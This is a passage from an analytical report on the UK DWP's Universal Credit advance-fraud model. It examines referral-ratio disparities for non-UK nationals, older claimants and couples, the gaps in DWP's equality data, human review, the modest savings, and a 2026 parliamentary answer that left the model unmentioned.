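| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
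| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

People over 65 had a referral ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The model referred non-UK nationals' requests to officials more than twice as often as those of UK nationals. Officials refused about the same share of referred requests in both groups, so the referrals were about equally accurate. However, because non-UK nationals were referred more often, they were at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request wrongly referred, which is the harm that Amsterdam tried to equalise. For people aged 55 to 65 the figure is at least 2.8, since their referrals were also wrong more often.

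DWP treats a result as good when both ratios lie on the same side of 1, so it approves the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. This rule is weak. The model referred couples' requests to officials almost as often as single people's, but officials were only about a quarter as likely to refuse the couples' requests. If they refused 40% of the requests referred from single people, they refused fewer than 10% of those from couples. This suggests that the model flagged couples on weaker grounds. It isn't proof, because average success rates don't reliably show what standard the model applied to each group, but DWP should have investigated the result instead of approving it.

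DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and for non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain it.

### What the British data leave out

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP measured. DWP analyses a characteristic from its optional equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of people answered, and too few of the people the model had flagged did so. The analysis therefore doesn't cover sex, ethnic origin or disability. Reported illness isn't a measure of disability, because the legal definition is different. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination and then used this as an excuse.

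DWP also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, and warns against using its figures on non-UK nationals to draw conclusions about any protected group. This seems to conflict with the Act, which includes nationality in its definition of race. According to Computer Weekly, DWP's earlier analysis, from February 2024, listed nationality among the protected characteristics. That analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, but DWP blacked out the details, so readers couldn't tell which ages or nationalities did worse. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* cites internal documents that show such disparities in several pilot tools too.

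A referral counts as "correct" if an official refused the request, which doesn't prove fraud. DWP also sends officials a random sample that includes requests the model classified as safe, so it could estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group. It has used the sample to show that the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection, but the published analysis doesn't break the sample down by group.

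The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, looked into the nationality gap and closed the matter in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was assured, based on classified information from DWP, that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. If so, the model did not use nationality directly and must have produced the referral ratio of 2.27 through other inputs.

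### Human review and savings

DWP's main defence is that a person always makes the decision. The official who receives a request doesn't see a risk rating or know that the model chose it, and some requests come from the random sample. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output. Computer Weekly asked DWP whether it had studied the problem but got no answer. A review can overturn a wrong flag, but the model will still have flagged one group more often. How much that matters depends on how heavily a flag burdens the person. Legitimate advances that went through review arrived a median of one day later, a much smaller burden than a home visit in Rotterdam.

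DWP's most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by catching about 7,000 requests for advances that officials then refused. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that this is about 2,300 refusals a year, equal to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. DWP replies that its controls as a whole have prevented far more, and that estimated fraud in advances has fallen to between nothing and £60 million a year. It hasn't disclosed what the model cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's publication that the small gains cast doubt on whether the tool is proportionate.

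### The October 2026 answer and the new trial

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) states that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gives no referral rates. It also lists the department's plans to save £14.6 billion by 2031 and puts overall benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22.

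The denial may be literally correct, because the advances model refers early payment requests to an official and doesn't open fraud investigations into claims. But the distinction let DWP avoid repeating even the age ratios it had published the year before, and an MP who relied on the answer would not have learned that the model existed.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks on whether people receive the right amount, which can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. Being flagged is therefore not always bad for a claimant. To measure discrimination,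 an analyst would have to compare how often each group is reviewed, and separate the reviews that raised a payment from those that cut it, stopped it or changed nothing.
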